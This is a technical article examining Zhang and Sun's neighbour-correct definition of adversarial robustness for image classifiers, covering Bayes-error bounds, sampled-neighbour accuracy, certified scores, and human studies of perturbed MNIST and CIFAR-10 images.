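For two equally common Gaussian classes on a line, with means five standard deviations on either side of zero, the best ordinary accuracy is 99.99997%. If ε is half a standard deviation, the exact limit under the standard definition is 99.9997%. The neighbour-correct limit is 0%, even though an input at the mean of one class has only about a 1 in 5 × 10²¹ chance of belonging to the other.

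The upper bound also depends on parts of the distribution that are too rare to observe in practice. Truncating each class at four standard deviations from its mean leaves a gap wider than 2ε between the classes, so the upper bound is 100%. Truncating at ten standard deviations instead lets each class reach exactly as far as the other's mean, so half of all inputs are uncertain and Theorem 3 gives an upper bound of 50%. These two versions of the data differ in fewer than one input in 10,000, so a test set of ordinary size could hardly distinguish them. Zhang and Sun illustrate uncertain inputs with truncated Gaussians, so the share of uncertain inputs in their figure depends on the truncation.

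Their Moons dataset has untruncated Gaussian noise, and they report an irreducible error of approximately 100% for it, as Theorem 3 requires. They also report approximately 100% for Chan. They calculate irreducible errors of 32.6% for FashionMNIST and 36.8% for CIFAR-10, which give upper bounds of 67.4% and 63.2%.

The image figures come from kernel density estimates. If the bumps in those estimates were Gaussian, every class would have some density at every possible image, and the exact answer would be 100% for these datasets too. A density of 10⁻³⁰ hardly affects the bound for the standard definition, but here it counts as much as a density of one half. A figure below 100% must therefore come either from bumps that end at a finite distance or from a cut-off below which the calculation treats a probability as zero, including a computer's rounding of extremely small numbers. The bound partly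 depends on this choice, which can't be determined from the images alone.

Ordinary accuracy falls much more gradually with label noise. Gottschling and colleagues changed 20% of the labels in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, to different labels chosen at random. Their calculated limits on accuracy were close to 100% for the clean data and fell with the noise, closely matching the drop in the accuracy of trained networks. If a distribution of unambiguous digits had this kind of noise, its Bayes error would be 20%. Its irreducible robustness error would be at least 22.2% by Corollary 1, and 100% by Theorem 3 because any digit could have any of the ten labels. Theorem 3 would also give 100% if the noise affected only one label in a million.

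### Why certified scores can exceed this bound

As Zhang and Sun point out, a classifier's certified robust accuracy can exceed the neighbour-correct bound without contradicting it, because the certificate proves only Formula 2, while the bound limits how often a classifier can satisfy Formulas 2 and 19 together. In the strip example, a complete verifier would certify the always-0 classifier at 95% of inputs, although the neighbour-correct limit is 90%.

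Certified networks also exceed the neighbour-correct bound in Zhang and Sun's own measurements. Their FashionMNIST network reached 73.78%, about six points above the bound of 67.4%, and their Moons network reached 84.24% against a bound of approximately zero. On CIFAR-10, their network's 60.12% and the best published result they cite, 62.84%, are both below the bound of 63.2%, but that doesn't confirm the bound, because nothing prevents a better network from exceeding it.

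If a classifier's certified robust accuracy is 95% and no classifier can satisfy both formulas at more than 90% of inputs, then at least 5% of inputs have a certificate and a neighbour with a possible label that differs from the prediction. For the always-0 classifier, these inputs are the centres just outside the strip, and the classifier does mislabel their neighbours inside it. For FashionMNIST, the same subtraction gives at least 6.3% of images, if the estimated bound is right. There the differing label could be one that the neighbour would have only once in a billion times, and neither the certificate nor the bound shows how many of these cases are mistakes worth correcting.

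## Why sampling more neighbours lowers the measured accuracy

Zhang and Sun also tried to measure how well their trained networks predict the neighbours' own labels. They collected labelled examples near each test input and checked the network's prediction on each one. The sampled-neighbour accuracy is the share of test inputs for which all these predictions are correct. It was lower than certified robust accuracy on all four of their datasets, and practically zero on two. But the result depends heavily on how many neighbours the tester collects.

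### The procedure

Zhang and Sun print two algorithms in an appendix, both written for inputs that consist of two numbers, like those in Moons and Chan. Algorithm 1 has four steps:

1. Generate 10,000 test inputs and, separately, a large reference sample of n labelled inputs.
2. For each test input, find every reference point within the distance threshold, using the ℓ∞ distance.
3. Run the classifier on those reference points and count the correct predictions.
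4. Pass the test input if the number of correct predictions equals the number of reference points found.

If 200 reference points lie near a test input and the classifier gets 199 of them right, the input fails, just as it would if the classifier got all 200 wrong.

Algorithm 1 does not use the test input's own label. It also does not check stability, so the prediction may change within the vicinity as long as it matches the labels there. In the strip example, the true rule would pass at every test input, although it is stable at only 90% of them. The algorithm's test is therefore closer to the ground-truth definition than to the neighbour-correct one, and its score can exceed certified robust accuracy.

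A test input with no reference points nearby also passes, because there are no neighbours to misclassify, so every classifier would score 100% if the reference sample were empty.

Algorithm 2 draws the test inputs and their neighbours from a single labelled sample. Each test input is at distance zero from itself, so it is always one of its own neighbours, and the classifier has to predict its label correctly. If no test input had other examples nearby, the score would equal ordinary accuracy. Zhang and Sun consider Algorithm 1 better suited to testing how a classifier handles new data, and they warn that Algorithm 2 can skew the result when neighbours are few. In their experiment, the difference between the two algorithms was almost negligible. That makes sense if most test inputs had many neighbours, since one more would rarely change the outcome.

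### The four results

The table compares the scores of the networks Zhang and Sun produced by certified training. The last column gives their upper bound for the neighbour-correct definition.

| Dataset | ε | Certified robust accuracy | Sampled-neighbour accuracy | Neighbour-correct bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moons | 0.15 | 84.24% | below 10⁻⁷ | about 0% |
| Chan | 0.15 | 32.35% | below 10⁻⁷ | about 0% |
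| FashionMNIST | 0.1 | 73.78% | 41.66% | 67.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 60.12% | 54.26% | 63.2% |

Zhang and Sun point out that the sampled-neighbour accuracy is always below the bound. They suggest that large drops in accuracy may be a reason to rethink the robustness requirement.

The agreement with the bound is weak evidence for it, because a score from a finite sample can exceed a correct bound. The bound counts a centre as a failure if any neighbour could have a second label, even if that label never occurs in the sample. For the two Gaussian classes with means five standard deviations on either side of zero, the neighbour-correct bound is 0%. But a reference sample of a million examples has only about a 25% chance of containing even one on the wrong side of zero, so a classifier that switches class at zero would almost always score 100%.

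### The product of posteriors

Adding reference points can turn a pass into a failure but never the reverse, so for a fixed set of test inputs, the score can only fall or stay the same as the reference sample grows.

Zhang and Sun explain the fall with a product of posteriors. The best a classifier can do is predict the most probable label at each neighbour. If the labels are independent, the highest probability of getting every sampled neighbour right is

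∏ over sampled neighbours x′ of [ max over k of p(k | x′) ]

The product in Equation 28 includes one factor for each time an input occurs in the sample. Suppose a neighbour's label is uncertain, so its most probable label has probability a < 1. After n occurrences of that neighbour, the product is at most aⁿ (Equation 29), which approaches zero as n grows (Equation 30).

In the noisy-threshold example, each label has a 5% chance of being flipped, so every factor is 0.95. With 10 neighbours, the best classifier passes with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 59.9%. With 100 neighbours the probability is 0.6%, and with 315 it is less than one in ten million.

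Equations 29 and 30 assume that the same input keeps recurring. Digital images can in principle recur, but two draws from a continuous distribution practically never coincide. The conclusion still holds if the uncertain inputs fill a region with positive probability, because new uncertain neighbours then keep appearing as the sample grows.

The sampled score falls more slowly when there is less noise. If the chance of a flipped label were one in a million instead of 5%, the best classifier would still pass 99.97% of the time with 315 neighbours, and about 16 million neighbours would be needed to bring its pass rate below 10⁻⁷. The neighbour-correct bound is 0% in both cases, so it can't distinguish heavy noise from negligible noise, whereas the sampled score can at a fixed number of neighbours.

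Zhang and Sun conclude from the limit that a classifier can be correct throughout a vicinity only if no neighbour has an uncertain label, and they use this to argue that "correct" should mean "equal to every label that could occur". The mathematics is right, but the same argument applies to a single unperturbed input. If its label is A 95% of the time, the chance that A is right on all n separate occasions is 0.95ⁿ, which also approaches zero as n grows. Yet the accuracy of predicting A there is 95%, because accuracy is an average over occasions. Equation 30 shows what happens if a classifier has to be right on every occasion, but it doesn't justify that requirement.

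### Real mistakes and noisy labels

A test input can fail because the classifier made a real mistake, predicting something other than a neighbour's most probable label, or because the neighbour happened to receive a less probable label. Sampling more neighbours finds more cases of both kinds, but they affect the score differently.

The always-0 classifier in the strip example makes real mistakes and faces no noise. Suppose a tester draws m neighbours evenly from each vicinity. A centre at a distance t from 0, with t less than 1, shares 1 − t of its vicinity with the strip, so it passes with probability tᵐ. All other centres pass. Averaged over all centres, the expected score is

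90% + 10% / (m + 1)

The table compares this score with the scores of two classifiers in the noisy-threshold example, the best classifier and one that wrongly switches at 0.5.

| Neighbours per test input | Always 0 (strip) | Switch at 0 (noisy threshold) | Switch at 0.5 (noisy threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 92.75% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 59.9% | 56.0% |
| 100 | 90.1% | 0.59% | 0.55% |
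| 315 | 90.03% | below 10⁻⁷ | below 10⁻⁷ |

Without noise, the measured score approaches 90% as the sample grows. This is the always-0 classifier's score under the ground-truth definition, so sampling more is worthwhile.

With noise, both scores fall towards zero as the number of neighbours grows, and so does the difference between the better and the worse classifier. With one neighbour per input, the scores differ by 2.25 percentage points, the same as the difference in ordinary accuracy. With 100 neighbours, they differ by about 0.04 points. In a test of 10,000 inputs, about 59 would pass for one classifier and 55 for the other, a difference that chance variation could easily hide.

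If the tester knew each neighbour's Bayes label and used it instead of the sampled label, the classifier that switches at 0 would score 100% with any number of neighbours. The other classifier's score would fall from 97.5% with one neighbour towards 92.5% as more were sampled, so more neighbours would make it easier to tell the two classifiers apart.

Without the Bayes labels, a tester could still plot the score against the number of neighbours, which would be informative if the score levelled off well above zero. If the score keeps falling, the cause could be either real mistakes or label noise. A classifier that made real mistakes in scattered spots covering 5% of every vicinity would get the same 59.9% and 0.6% as the best classifier does with 5% label noise. To distinguish the two, the tester would have to inspect the neighbours that caused the failures or collect several labels for each.

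Zhang and Sun report only one sampled-neighbour accuracy for each dataset, but they plot ordinary accuracy and certified robust accuracy on Moons against the number of test examples. Both settle slightly below their calculated limits. A larger test sample only reduces chance variation in those two measures. Sampled-neighbour accuracy also depends on the number of reference points. More test inputs still reduce chance variation, but more reference points make the requirement stricter because the classifier has to match more labels at once.

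Two testers can therefore compare their scores only if they use the same number of neighbours. They could instead report the average share of neighbours that the classifier gets right, which is 95% for the best classifier in the noisy-threshold example, whatever the sample size. A test can also tolerate some deviations within each vicinity. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) studies this approach as probabilistic robustness.

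### The near-zero scores on Moons and Chan

Moons and Chan have the same sampled-neighbour accuracy, practically zero, although the Moons network is nearly optimal and the Chan network is poor. After certified training, the Moons network had an ordinary error of 10.3%, close to the Bayes error of 8.5%. The Chan network had an ordinary error of 35.1%, against a Bayes error of 5.4%.

Zhang and Sun also don't explain how they arrived at "less than 10⁻⁷". With 10,000 test inputs, the smallest possible share above zero is 10⁻⁴, so either no test input passed or the figure comes from a calculation such as the product in Equation 28.

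A count of zero would support a much weaker statement. If none of 10,000 randomly chosen inputs passes, a tester can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 3 in 10,000. To show by counting that it is below 10⁻⁷, the tester would need about 30 million inputs, and all of them would have to fail.

Errors in Moons are concentrated where the two half-circles come close to each other, and a calculation of the score would have to allow for this. If every neighbour had the same 8.54% chance of a label the classifier gets wrong, 181 neighbours per input would push the score below 10⁻⁷. On the outer side of a half-circle, however, labels from the other class are much rarer, so a test input there fails only if the reference sample is much larger. Under Algorithm 1, an outlying test input with no reference points nearby passes automatically.

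These easy inputs matter because the score is the average of the inputs' individual pass probabilities. Suppose half of the test inputs had a 10% error rate among their neighbours and the other half had none. The average error rate would be 5%. An input with that error rate would have about a 0.6% chance of passing with 100 neighbours, but the score would be about 50%. For the true average in Moons to be below 10⁻⁷, fewer than one input in ten million could be almost certain to pass. Zhang and Sun don't give the size of the reference sample, so a reader can't judge whether it was large enough for that.

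### Neighbours of images

Zhang and Sun don't explain, in the paper or on their project page, how they obtained or labelled the neighbours of FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 images.

The reported score of 54.26% can't have come from running the printed algorithms with only the dataset's own images as neighbours. Few labelled CIFAR-10 photographs, if any, are likely to be within 2/255 of another, so Algorithm 1 would pass nearly every test image for lack of neighbours, and Algorithm 2 would give roughly the network's ordinary accuracy of 75.32%. The neighbours were probably artificial images, or the test included some further condition.

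The scores show that the neighbours were not all given the label of their centre. The network has a certificate at 60.12% of the CIFAR-10 test images, which proves that it predicts the centre's label at every neighbour of those images. With inherited labels, all of these images would pass and the score would be at least 60.12%, but the measured score is lower. If both scores come from the same network, test images and ε, the difference between them means that at least 5.9% of the images have a certificate and a sampled neighbour whose label differs from the centre's. For FashionMNIST, the figure is at least 32.1%.

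For these images, the test gives no new information about the network, because the certificate already determines its prediction at every neighbour. Whether an image passes depends only on the labels its neighbours received. The drop in the score could therefore reflect real boundaries between classes, ambiguous images or an artificial labelling method.

The labels may have come from the kernel density estimates that Zhang and Sun used for their bounds. They could have generated an artificial image close to the centre and drawn its label in proportion to the estimated class densities there. Wider kernels would then generally produce more neighbours with unexpected labels, so the score would depend on kernel width as well as the number of neighbours. Having people label the neighbours would avoid this problem, but it would have been a large project, and the paper doesn't mention one.

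The difference between the two datasets is also hard to interpret. FashionMNIST's score fell by more than five times as many points as CIFAR-10's, but its ε of 0.1 allows each pixel to change by about 25 brightness steps, compared with two for CIFAR-10. The number of sampled neighbours may also have differed.

### Why a pass is not a certificate

Zhang and Sun call the sampled score a form of certified robust accuracy, but passing a finite sample proves nothing about the neighbours outside it. A classifier that is wrong on 1% of a vicinity has a 37% chance of passing a test with 100 randomly drawn neighbours. Adversarial examples can also be so rare that random sampling almost never finds them, even though an attacker who searches for the largest prediction error finds them easily.

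If a classifier is right on all of m randomly drawn neighbours, a tester can instead say with 95% confidence that its error rate on such neighbours is below about 3/m, or roughly 1% for 315 neighbours. *Towards Precise Observations of Neural Model Robustness in Classification* (2024) proposes a robustness metric that uses hypothesis testing, the standard method for drawing such conclusions from a sample. An error rate of up to 1% may be acceptable when perturbations are random, but an attacker needs only one misclassified neighbour.

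Randomised smoothing also relies on sampling, but it provides a guarantee for every neighbour. Cohen and colleagues used it to certify 49% accuracy on ImageNet for perturbations with an ℓ2 norm below 0.5. The guarantee is possible because the smoothed classifier's class probabilities can change only gradually between inputs. But true labels can change abruptly, so correct predictions at any number of sampled neighbours don't guarantee a correct prediction at another.

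A failure is more conclusive than a pass. If the classifier predicts a different label from the one sampled with a neighbour, it violates Formula 19 at that centre, because that input and label did occur together. Whether the prediction was also a mistake depends on whether the sampled label was the most probable one for that input.

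## Whether permitted perturbations change the label in real data

The standard definition treats the centre's label as correct for every neighbour. For pictures, researchers can check this by showing people some neighbours and asking what they see. People can't check every neighbour, but a single one whose correct label differs from the centre's disproves the assumption for that centre. It therefore makes sense to search for the neighbours whose correct labels are most likely to differ and show people only those.

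### Handwritten digits that turn into other digits

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) ran such a study on MNIST, the dataset of handwritten digits, in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. The same five researchers extended it in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020). They looked for "invariance adversarial examples", which are neighbours that people label differently from the centre but the classifier labels the same. The always-0 classifier in the strip example makes this kind of error at neighbours of 0.8.

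An MNIST image has 28 by 28 grey pixels, with brightness from 0 for black to 1 for white. The researchers used the ℓ∞ distance with ε = 0.3 and ε = 0.4. At ε = 0.4, a black pixel can become as bright as 0.4 and a white one as dark as 0.6, so a faint version of another digit can appear while the original strokes fade. (At ε = 0.5, a uniformly grey image would be a neighbour of every digit.)

Their automated search worked in four steps:

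1. Take a test image and choose a digit that it could plausibly become. For a 1, they chose a 4 or a 7.
2. Slightly rotate, shift, shear and resize the training images of that digit, which should leave them recognisable.
3. Find the resulting image that is closest to the test image.
4. Move each pixel of the test image towards it by at most ε.

The researchers ran this search on 100 randomly chosen test images. One researcher also altered 50 test images by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit. Neither method used a classifier, so the same images could be used to test any network.

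Forty people then classified 100 images each, half of which were unaltered. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on a new digit. The table also includes a search that used the ℓ0 distance, which is the number of pixels changed, regardless of how much each one changes.

| Images shown | Share with a changed label |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| ε = 0.3, automated | 21% |
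| ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ε = 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |
| About 25 pixels changed, automated | 55% |

Careless answers can't explain these results, because all the evaluators gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits. The exact percentages are less certain. Jacobsen and colleagues report 21% in a table for ε = 0.3, but in the text they count only 14 images on which 70% of people agreed on a new digit. The higher figure probably includes every image for which a new digit was the most common answer. The hand-made sets are also small, and with 50 images the 88% could easily be off by nine percentage points either way.

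Even so, the assumption fails for many digits at these distances. A better search could only find more of them, as the jump from 37% to 88% shows. If human labels are the standard, no classifier could satisfy the neighbour-correct definition at more than about 12% of MNIST digits when ε is 0.4.

### A certified network compared with people

Tramèr and colleagues tested a network whose developers had proved that it met the standard definition at 87% of MNIST test images for ε = 0.4. The network predicted the original label on 96% of the 100 automatically generated images for that ε, but agreed with the human evaluators on 63%. On the 50 hand-made images, it agreed with the evaluators 12% of the time.

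These last two figures equal 100% minus the percentage of labels that changed (100% − 37% = 63% and 100% − 88% = 12%). A classifier that gave every altered image its original label would get the same scores. The disagreement therefore shows that the labels changed and gives no new information about the network, which behaved as certified.

If 87% of test images have a certificate and 88% have a neighbour that people would label differently, at least 75% have both. The network must mislabel a neighbour of each of these images, so its score under the ground-truth definition is at most about 25%, though the small number of hand-made images makes this estimate uncertain.

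A network without such a certificate can sometimes predict the new label. An ordinary network agreed with people on 51% of the automated images at ε = 0.4 whose label had changed. Binary-ABS, a defence that withstands known attacks on 60% of test images at this distance, agreed with them on 8%. Tramèr and colleagues trained several networks on attacked images and found that agreement with people fell as the training ε rose.

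Even networks trained with an ε below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary network. The standard definition doesn't require their mistakes on images at ε = 0.3 or 0.4, which lie outside the vicinities they were trained for. But a small ε evidently doesn't guarantee that a network will respond to real changes farther away. Rotating and shifting the training images improved agreement with people, though the networks trained for large perturbations still did worse than the ordinary one.

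### How such a network can pass its tests

A network that ignores changes to the correct label can still have excellent test results if the dataset contains no images on which this causes errors. Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, depending on whether its brightness is above 0.5. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so this hardly affects ordinary accuracy, and it removes most perturbations smaller than 0.5. But it can also make a 1 identical to an altered version that people read as a 4, and the classifier then has to give both the same label.

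Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a simple model. Suppose the true label is the sign of one coordinate, which is always −0.5 or 0.5. A second coordinate, always −1 or 1, has little to do with the label in general, but almost always agrees with it in the tidy dataset that developers use for training and testing. A classifier that uses only the second coordinate scores almost 100% under the standard definition for any ε up to 0.99, because no permitted change can reverse that coordinate's sign.

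However, a change of just over 0.5 to the first coordinate reverses the true label. At ε = 0.99, this classifier therefore mislabels some neighbours of every centre, and its nearly perfect certified score does not reflect these errors. MNIST may contain similar shortcuts. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 helps to predict whether an MNIST image is an 8, even under perturbations of 0.4, but it is presumably a poor predictor of 8s in handwriting generally.

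Testing only for changed predictions can miss half of a classifier's weaknesses. In another example from Jacobsen and colleagues, a classifier predicts which of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, an input with 500 coordinates lies on. It ignores ten of the coordinates but is still right on nearly 100% of test inputs.

An attacker can take an input on the inner sphere and increase the coordinates that the classifier ignores until the input reaches the outer sphere. This changes the true label but not the prediction. For an input on the outer sphere, the attacker can shrink the coordinates that the classifier uses and increase the ignored ones to compensate, which changes the prediction while keeping the input on the outer sphere. A conventional attack finds only the failures that start on the outer sphere.

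### Distances between classes

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) obtained a result that seems to support the opposite conclusion. For four image datasets, they measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the closest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances they found, next to the ε they describe as typical. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains photographs from some of ImageNet's classes.

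| Dataset | Typical ε | 2ε | Closest pair, training–training | Closest pair, test–training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The training figure for SVHN leaves out three of 73,257 images, because one image occurs twice with different labels and another is extremely noisy. Restricted ImageNet has a few similar cases. Apart from these exceptions, every measured distance between differently labelled images is greater than 2ε, so no such pair shares a neighbour.

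Yang and colleagues proved that a perfect score under the standard definition is possible whenever the classes are at least 2r apart and ε is no larger than r. Their classifier gives each input the label of the closest class. A centre starts at least 2r from every other class, so after a move of less than r it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, and the prediction stays the same.

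They concluded that robustness need not reduce accuracy on such data, and that the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods. The networks they trained for robustness did much better on training images than on test images, and dropout, a standard remedy for this, narrowed the gap. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) cites their result against the view that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is inevitable.

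The measurements also cast doubt on the claimed ceiling of 67.49% for CIFAR-10. It could hold on the test set only if thousands of its images had a differently labelled counterpart within four brightness steps, and the closest pair in the table is 54 steps apart. Yang and colleagues didn't compare test images with each other, but it is very unlikely that so many of them are that close together. They caution that the distribution behind a dataset may contain closer pairs, though these must be rare if so few turn up among tens of thousands of images.

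But class separation doesn't show that neighbours keep their label, because it concerns distances between images in the dataset, and most images in a vicinity are not in the dataset. At ε = 0.3, two images share a neighbour only if they are within 0.6 of each other. The closest pair of MNIST training images is 0.737 apart, so the classifier from the proof would be certified at every training image. Yet when a researcher altered images by hand within the 0.3 limit, people saw a different digit in about a quarter of them. The classifier would therefore be wrong about some neighbours despite its perfect certified score.

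A short distance between classes can disprove the assumption that neighbours keep the original image's label, though. When two differently labelled images share a neighbour, its label must differ from at least one of theirs. This happens in MNIST at ε = 0.4, because the smallest distance between classes, 0.737, is less than 2ε = 0.8. In CIFAR-10, it happens for at least one pair once ε reaches about 27/255. Below that value, the distances can't show whether the label changes, so someone has to look at the neighbours.

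### What disagreement about an image shows

Zhang and Sun respond to the class-separation result by pointing out that annotators disagreed on over a third of the CIFAR-10 test images. The annotations come from CIFAR-10H, for which Peterson and colleagues had several people classify each of the 10,000 test images.

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, used the same votes to measure how uncertain each image is. Let η(k) be the share of people who chose class k, and let c be the label that the image has in CIFAR-10. The label uncertainty of the image is

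1 − η(c) + (largest η(k) among the other classes)

It is 0 if everyone chose c, 1 if another class got as many votes as c, and 2 if everyone chose the same other class. With 50 votes, one dissenter gives 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04, and a split of 45 to 5 gives 0.2.

More than 80% of the images have a label uncertainty below 0.1, and only around 2% exceed 0.7, the value for a split of about 65 to 35 between two labels. Many of the images in the third that Zhang and Sun report therefore had only one or two dissenting votes, which could be mistakes.

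This matters a great deal for the neighbour-correct definition, under which no classifier can pass at an uncertain image. If a single dissenting vote makes an image uncertain, the upper bound for CIFAR-10 is below 67% even without perturbations. If the threshold for uncertainty is 0.1, the bound from these images alone is over 80%, and if the threshold is 0.7, it is about 98%.

Uncertainty about an image's label also does not show that the label changes around it. If a blurred photograph and every image within two brightness steps of it got 60% of votes for "cat" and 40% for "dog", the most probable label would be the same for all of them. A label can also change near an image that people agree on. In the MNIST study, people agreed almost perfectly on the unaltered digits, but at ε = 0.4 most of those digits had a neighbour that people read as something else. A label may be more likely to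 change near an image with almost evenly split votes, because a small alteration could change which label gets the most votes. Testing this would require votes on the altered images, and CIFAR-10H contains votes only on the originals.

The reply shows that some CIFAR-10 images are ambiguous, which the distances between classes can't rule out, but it doesn't show that permitted perturbations turn one class into another.

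### Adding label uncertainty to a robustness limit

Zhang and Evans used these votes to improve an earlier robustness limit that ignored labels. The earlier limit starts from the ground-truth definition and assumes that a classifier makes ordinary errors on some set of inputs E. An attacker succeeds at every centre within ε of E, because a permitted perturbation can move the centre into E. The limit is set by the E that has the fewest inputs within ε of it, among all sets that contain at least a share α of inputs.

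That calculation can place the errors where no sensible classifier would make them. For two Gaussian classes, Zhang and Evans proved that the best location for a small error set is a region far to one side of the boundary between the classes, where inputs are easiest to classify.

They therefore required the average label uncertainty within E to be at least 0.17. They chose this value because the errors of leading robust networks on CIFAR-10 had an average uncertainty between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with an average below 0.1 across all test images. A search algorithm then built E step by step from boxes in the space of images.

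For ε = 8/255 and an ordinary error of about 8%, the estimated limit fell from 90% without labels to 82% with them. The best trained network at the time reached 66%. Under the new estimate, an attacker could add at least 10 percentage points to the 8% of ordinary errors, compared with at least 2 under the older one.

The new estimate is more realistic about where errors occur, but it is not a limit on all classifiers. A classifier with no ordinary errors has an empty set E, so an attacker can't move any input into it. The search may also have missed a set with fewer inputs nearby, in which case the true limit for this kind of classifier is above 82%. No one labelled perturbed images for the estimate, so it can't show how often perturbations change a label.

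In another experiment, they let a robust network abstain on the most ambiguous 2% of test images, those with an uncertainty above 0.7. Its accuracy under attack at ε = 8/255 rose from 59.5% to 60.4%, close to the 60.7% it would have reached if it had failed on all of those images. Ambiguous images are therefore harder than average. But the network failed on about 40% of all images, and fewer than 20% have an uncertainty above 0.1, so ambiguity in the original images can account for at most about half of its failures, and probably much less.

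Few other datasets have such votes. Zhang and Evans tried to replace them with a method that uses a network's predicted probabilities to find labelling errors, but on CIFAR-10 the images it flagged didn't match those that people found uncertain.

### Where the dispute matters

For colour photographs, whether a perturbation changes the label depends mostly on its size. Tramèr and colleagues cite experiments in which ℓ∞ perturbations of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images, and others in which perturbations of 32/255 could turn one CIFAR-10 class into another. On ImageNet, a perturbation of 16/255 made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet class. Some researchers have tried to train CIFAR-10 networks whose predictions don't change under perturbations of 32/255, and those networks may well be insensitive to changes that people would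 notice.

The type of distance matters too. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, which took an ℓ2 perturbation of 19. Random noise of the same size left the bird easy to recognise. A classifier that is stable at this distance would have to label the pineapple a goldfinch. But Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet certificates at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 cover perturbations almost 40 times smaller, so this example isn't evidence against them.

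Whether perturbations change the label is less clear on CIFAR-10 at intermediate distances. In the human evaluation in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), people no longer assigned some attacked images to the original class. These images cause the opposite problem to the MNIST digits. If a network changes its prediction on one of them and people agree with the new label, the standard definition still counts the change as a failure, so robust accuracy understates how often the network is right.

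It is also unclear whether perturbations within ε = 0.1, the radius Zhang and Sun used for FashionMNIST, change labels in that dataset. Neither the MNIST study nor the distance measurements covered it, and some of its classes, such as shirts and pullovers, look more alike than most digits do.

Whether neighbours must be correctly labelled matters a great deal on MNIST at ε = 0.3 or more, because people see a different digit in many permitted neighbours. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, probably few people would see a cat in one image and a dog in another that differs by two brightness steps. Zhang and Sun's sampled neighbours had a different label from the centre for at least 5.9% of the images at that distance, but people shown the same neighbours would probably confirm few of those changes. At that distance, the requirement mostly matters for photographs that were already ambiguous.

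## The arguments for and against requiring correct neighbours

People can say which digit they see in a perturbed image, but their answers don't settle whether robustness should depend on the neighbours' own labels. Two arguments support requiring neighbours to be correctly labelled, one based on the purpose of a certificate and the other on what it proves. The three arguments against are that neighbours have no recorded labels, that a standard every classifier fails can't be used to rank classifiers, and that learning to meet the requirement can take an enormous amount of data.

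### The purpose of a certificate

1. People want a certificate at an input so that they can rule out wrong predictions near it.
2. A prediction at a neighbour is wrong if it differs from the neighbour's own label.
3. The standard definition compares predictions only with the centre's label.
4. Therefore, robustness should also require each prediction to match the neighbour's own label.

The main objection is to premise 2. An attacker changes how an object looks but not what it is, so the altered input should inherit the centre's label, as with the spam email that loses a word. Zhang and Sun also mention attacks that mislead road sign recognition in self-driving cars. If labels are always inherited, the standard definition already uses the correct label.

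A photograph of a stop sign with stickers on it should still be labelled "stop", because it shows a stop sign and drivers must still stop there. Premise 2 is therefore true in this case, and the standard and neighbour-correct definitions require the same thing. The objection shows that the extra requirement is unnecessary for the sign, but not that it is mistaken.

By contrast, altering a handwritten digit can change its correct label. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* shows a 3 from MNIST that someone could easily turn into an 8. People would then read it as an 8, and a digit classifier should too. The inherited label would be wrong, and a certificate that the prediction remains 3 would guarantee a mistake. People do see a different digit in many of the neighbours that the larger MNIST perturbations permit.

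The stickers and the new pen strokes both change a physical object. The important difference is that only the pen strokes change the property that the label records, which for a digit is how it reads. The stickers don't change what the sign requires of drivers.

Whether neighbours should be correctly labelled depends on the task. If a fraudster turns a 3 on a cheque into an 8, a machine that reads the cheque as it now appears should output 8, but the bank wants to know that the customer wrote 3.

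Premise 2 therefore holds once we specify what the label records. However, the argument supports the ground-truth definition more than the neighbour-correct one. A classifier that changes its prediction from 3 to 8 exactly when the digit changes makes no mistakes, so the premises do not require its prediction to be stable as well.

### Whether a stable prediction is a correct one

A separate requirement would be unnecessary if a correct and stable prediction were always correct for the neighbours too. The argument from logic denies this:

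1. A certificate proves that the prediction is correct at the centre and stable around it.
2. These two facts do not entail that the prediction is correct at the neighbours.
3. Therefore, anyone who wants correct neighbours must require them separately or make an assumption about their labels.

One counterexample is enough to establish premise 2. In the strip example, the label is 1 only between −0.5 and 0.5. A classifier that always predicts 0 is correct at 0.8 and stable around it, but wrong at the neighbour 0.4.

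The more general argument in Zhang and Sun's appendix, which an earlier section outlined, has five steps:

1. Suppose that a correct centre and a stable prediction always guaranteed correct neighbours.
2. Any two neighbours of the same centre would then receive the same prediction, and it would be right for both. They would therefore have the same label.
3. Every input is its own neighbour, so any two inputs within ε of each other would have the same label.
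4. In a connected space, a path of steps no longer than ε leads from any input to any other. The label would stay the same at every step, so all inputs would share one label.
5. A classification problem has at least two labels, so the supposition is false.

Their Equation 31 expresses step 2:

¬∃ (x, y), (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) ∈ X × Y : d(x₁, x) ≤ ε ∧ d(x₂, x) ≤ ε ∧ y₂ ≠ y₁

Equation 32 expresses step 3:

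∀ (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) ∈ X × Y : d(x₁, x₂) ≤ ε → y₁ = y₂

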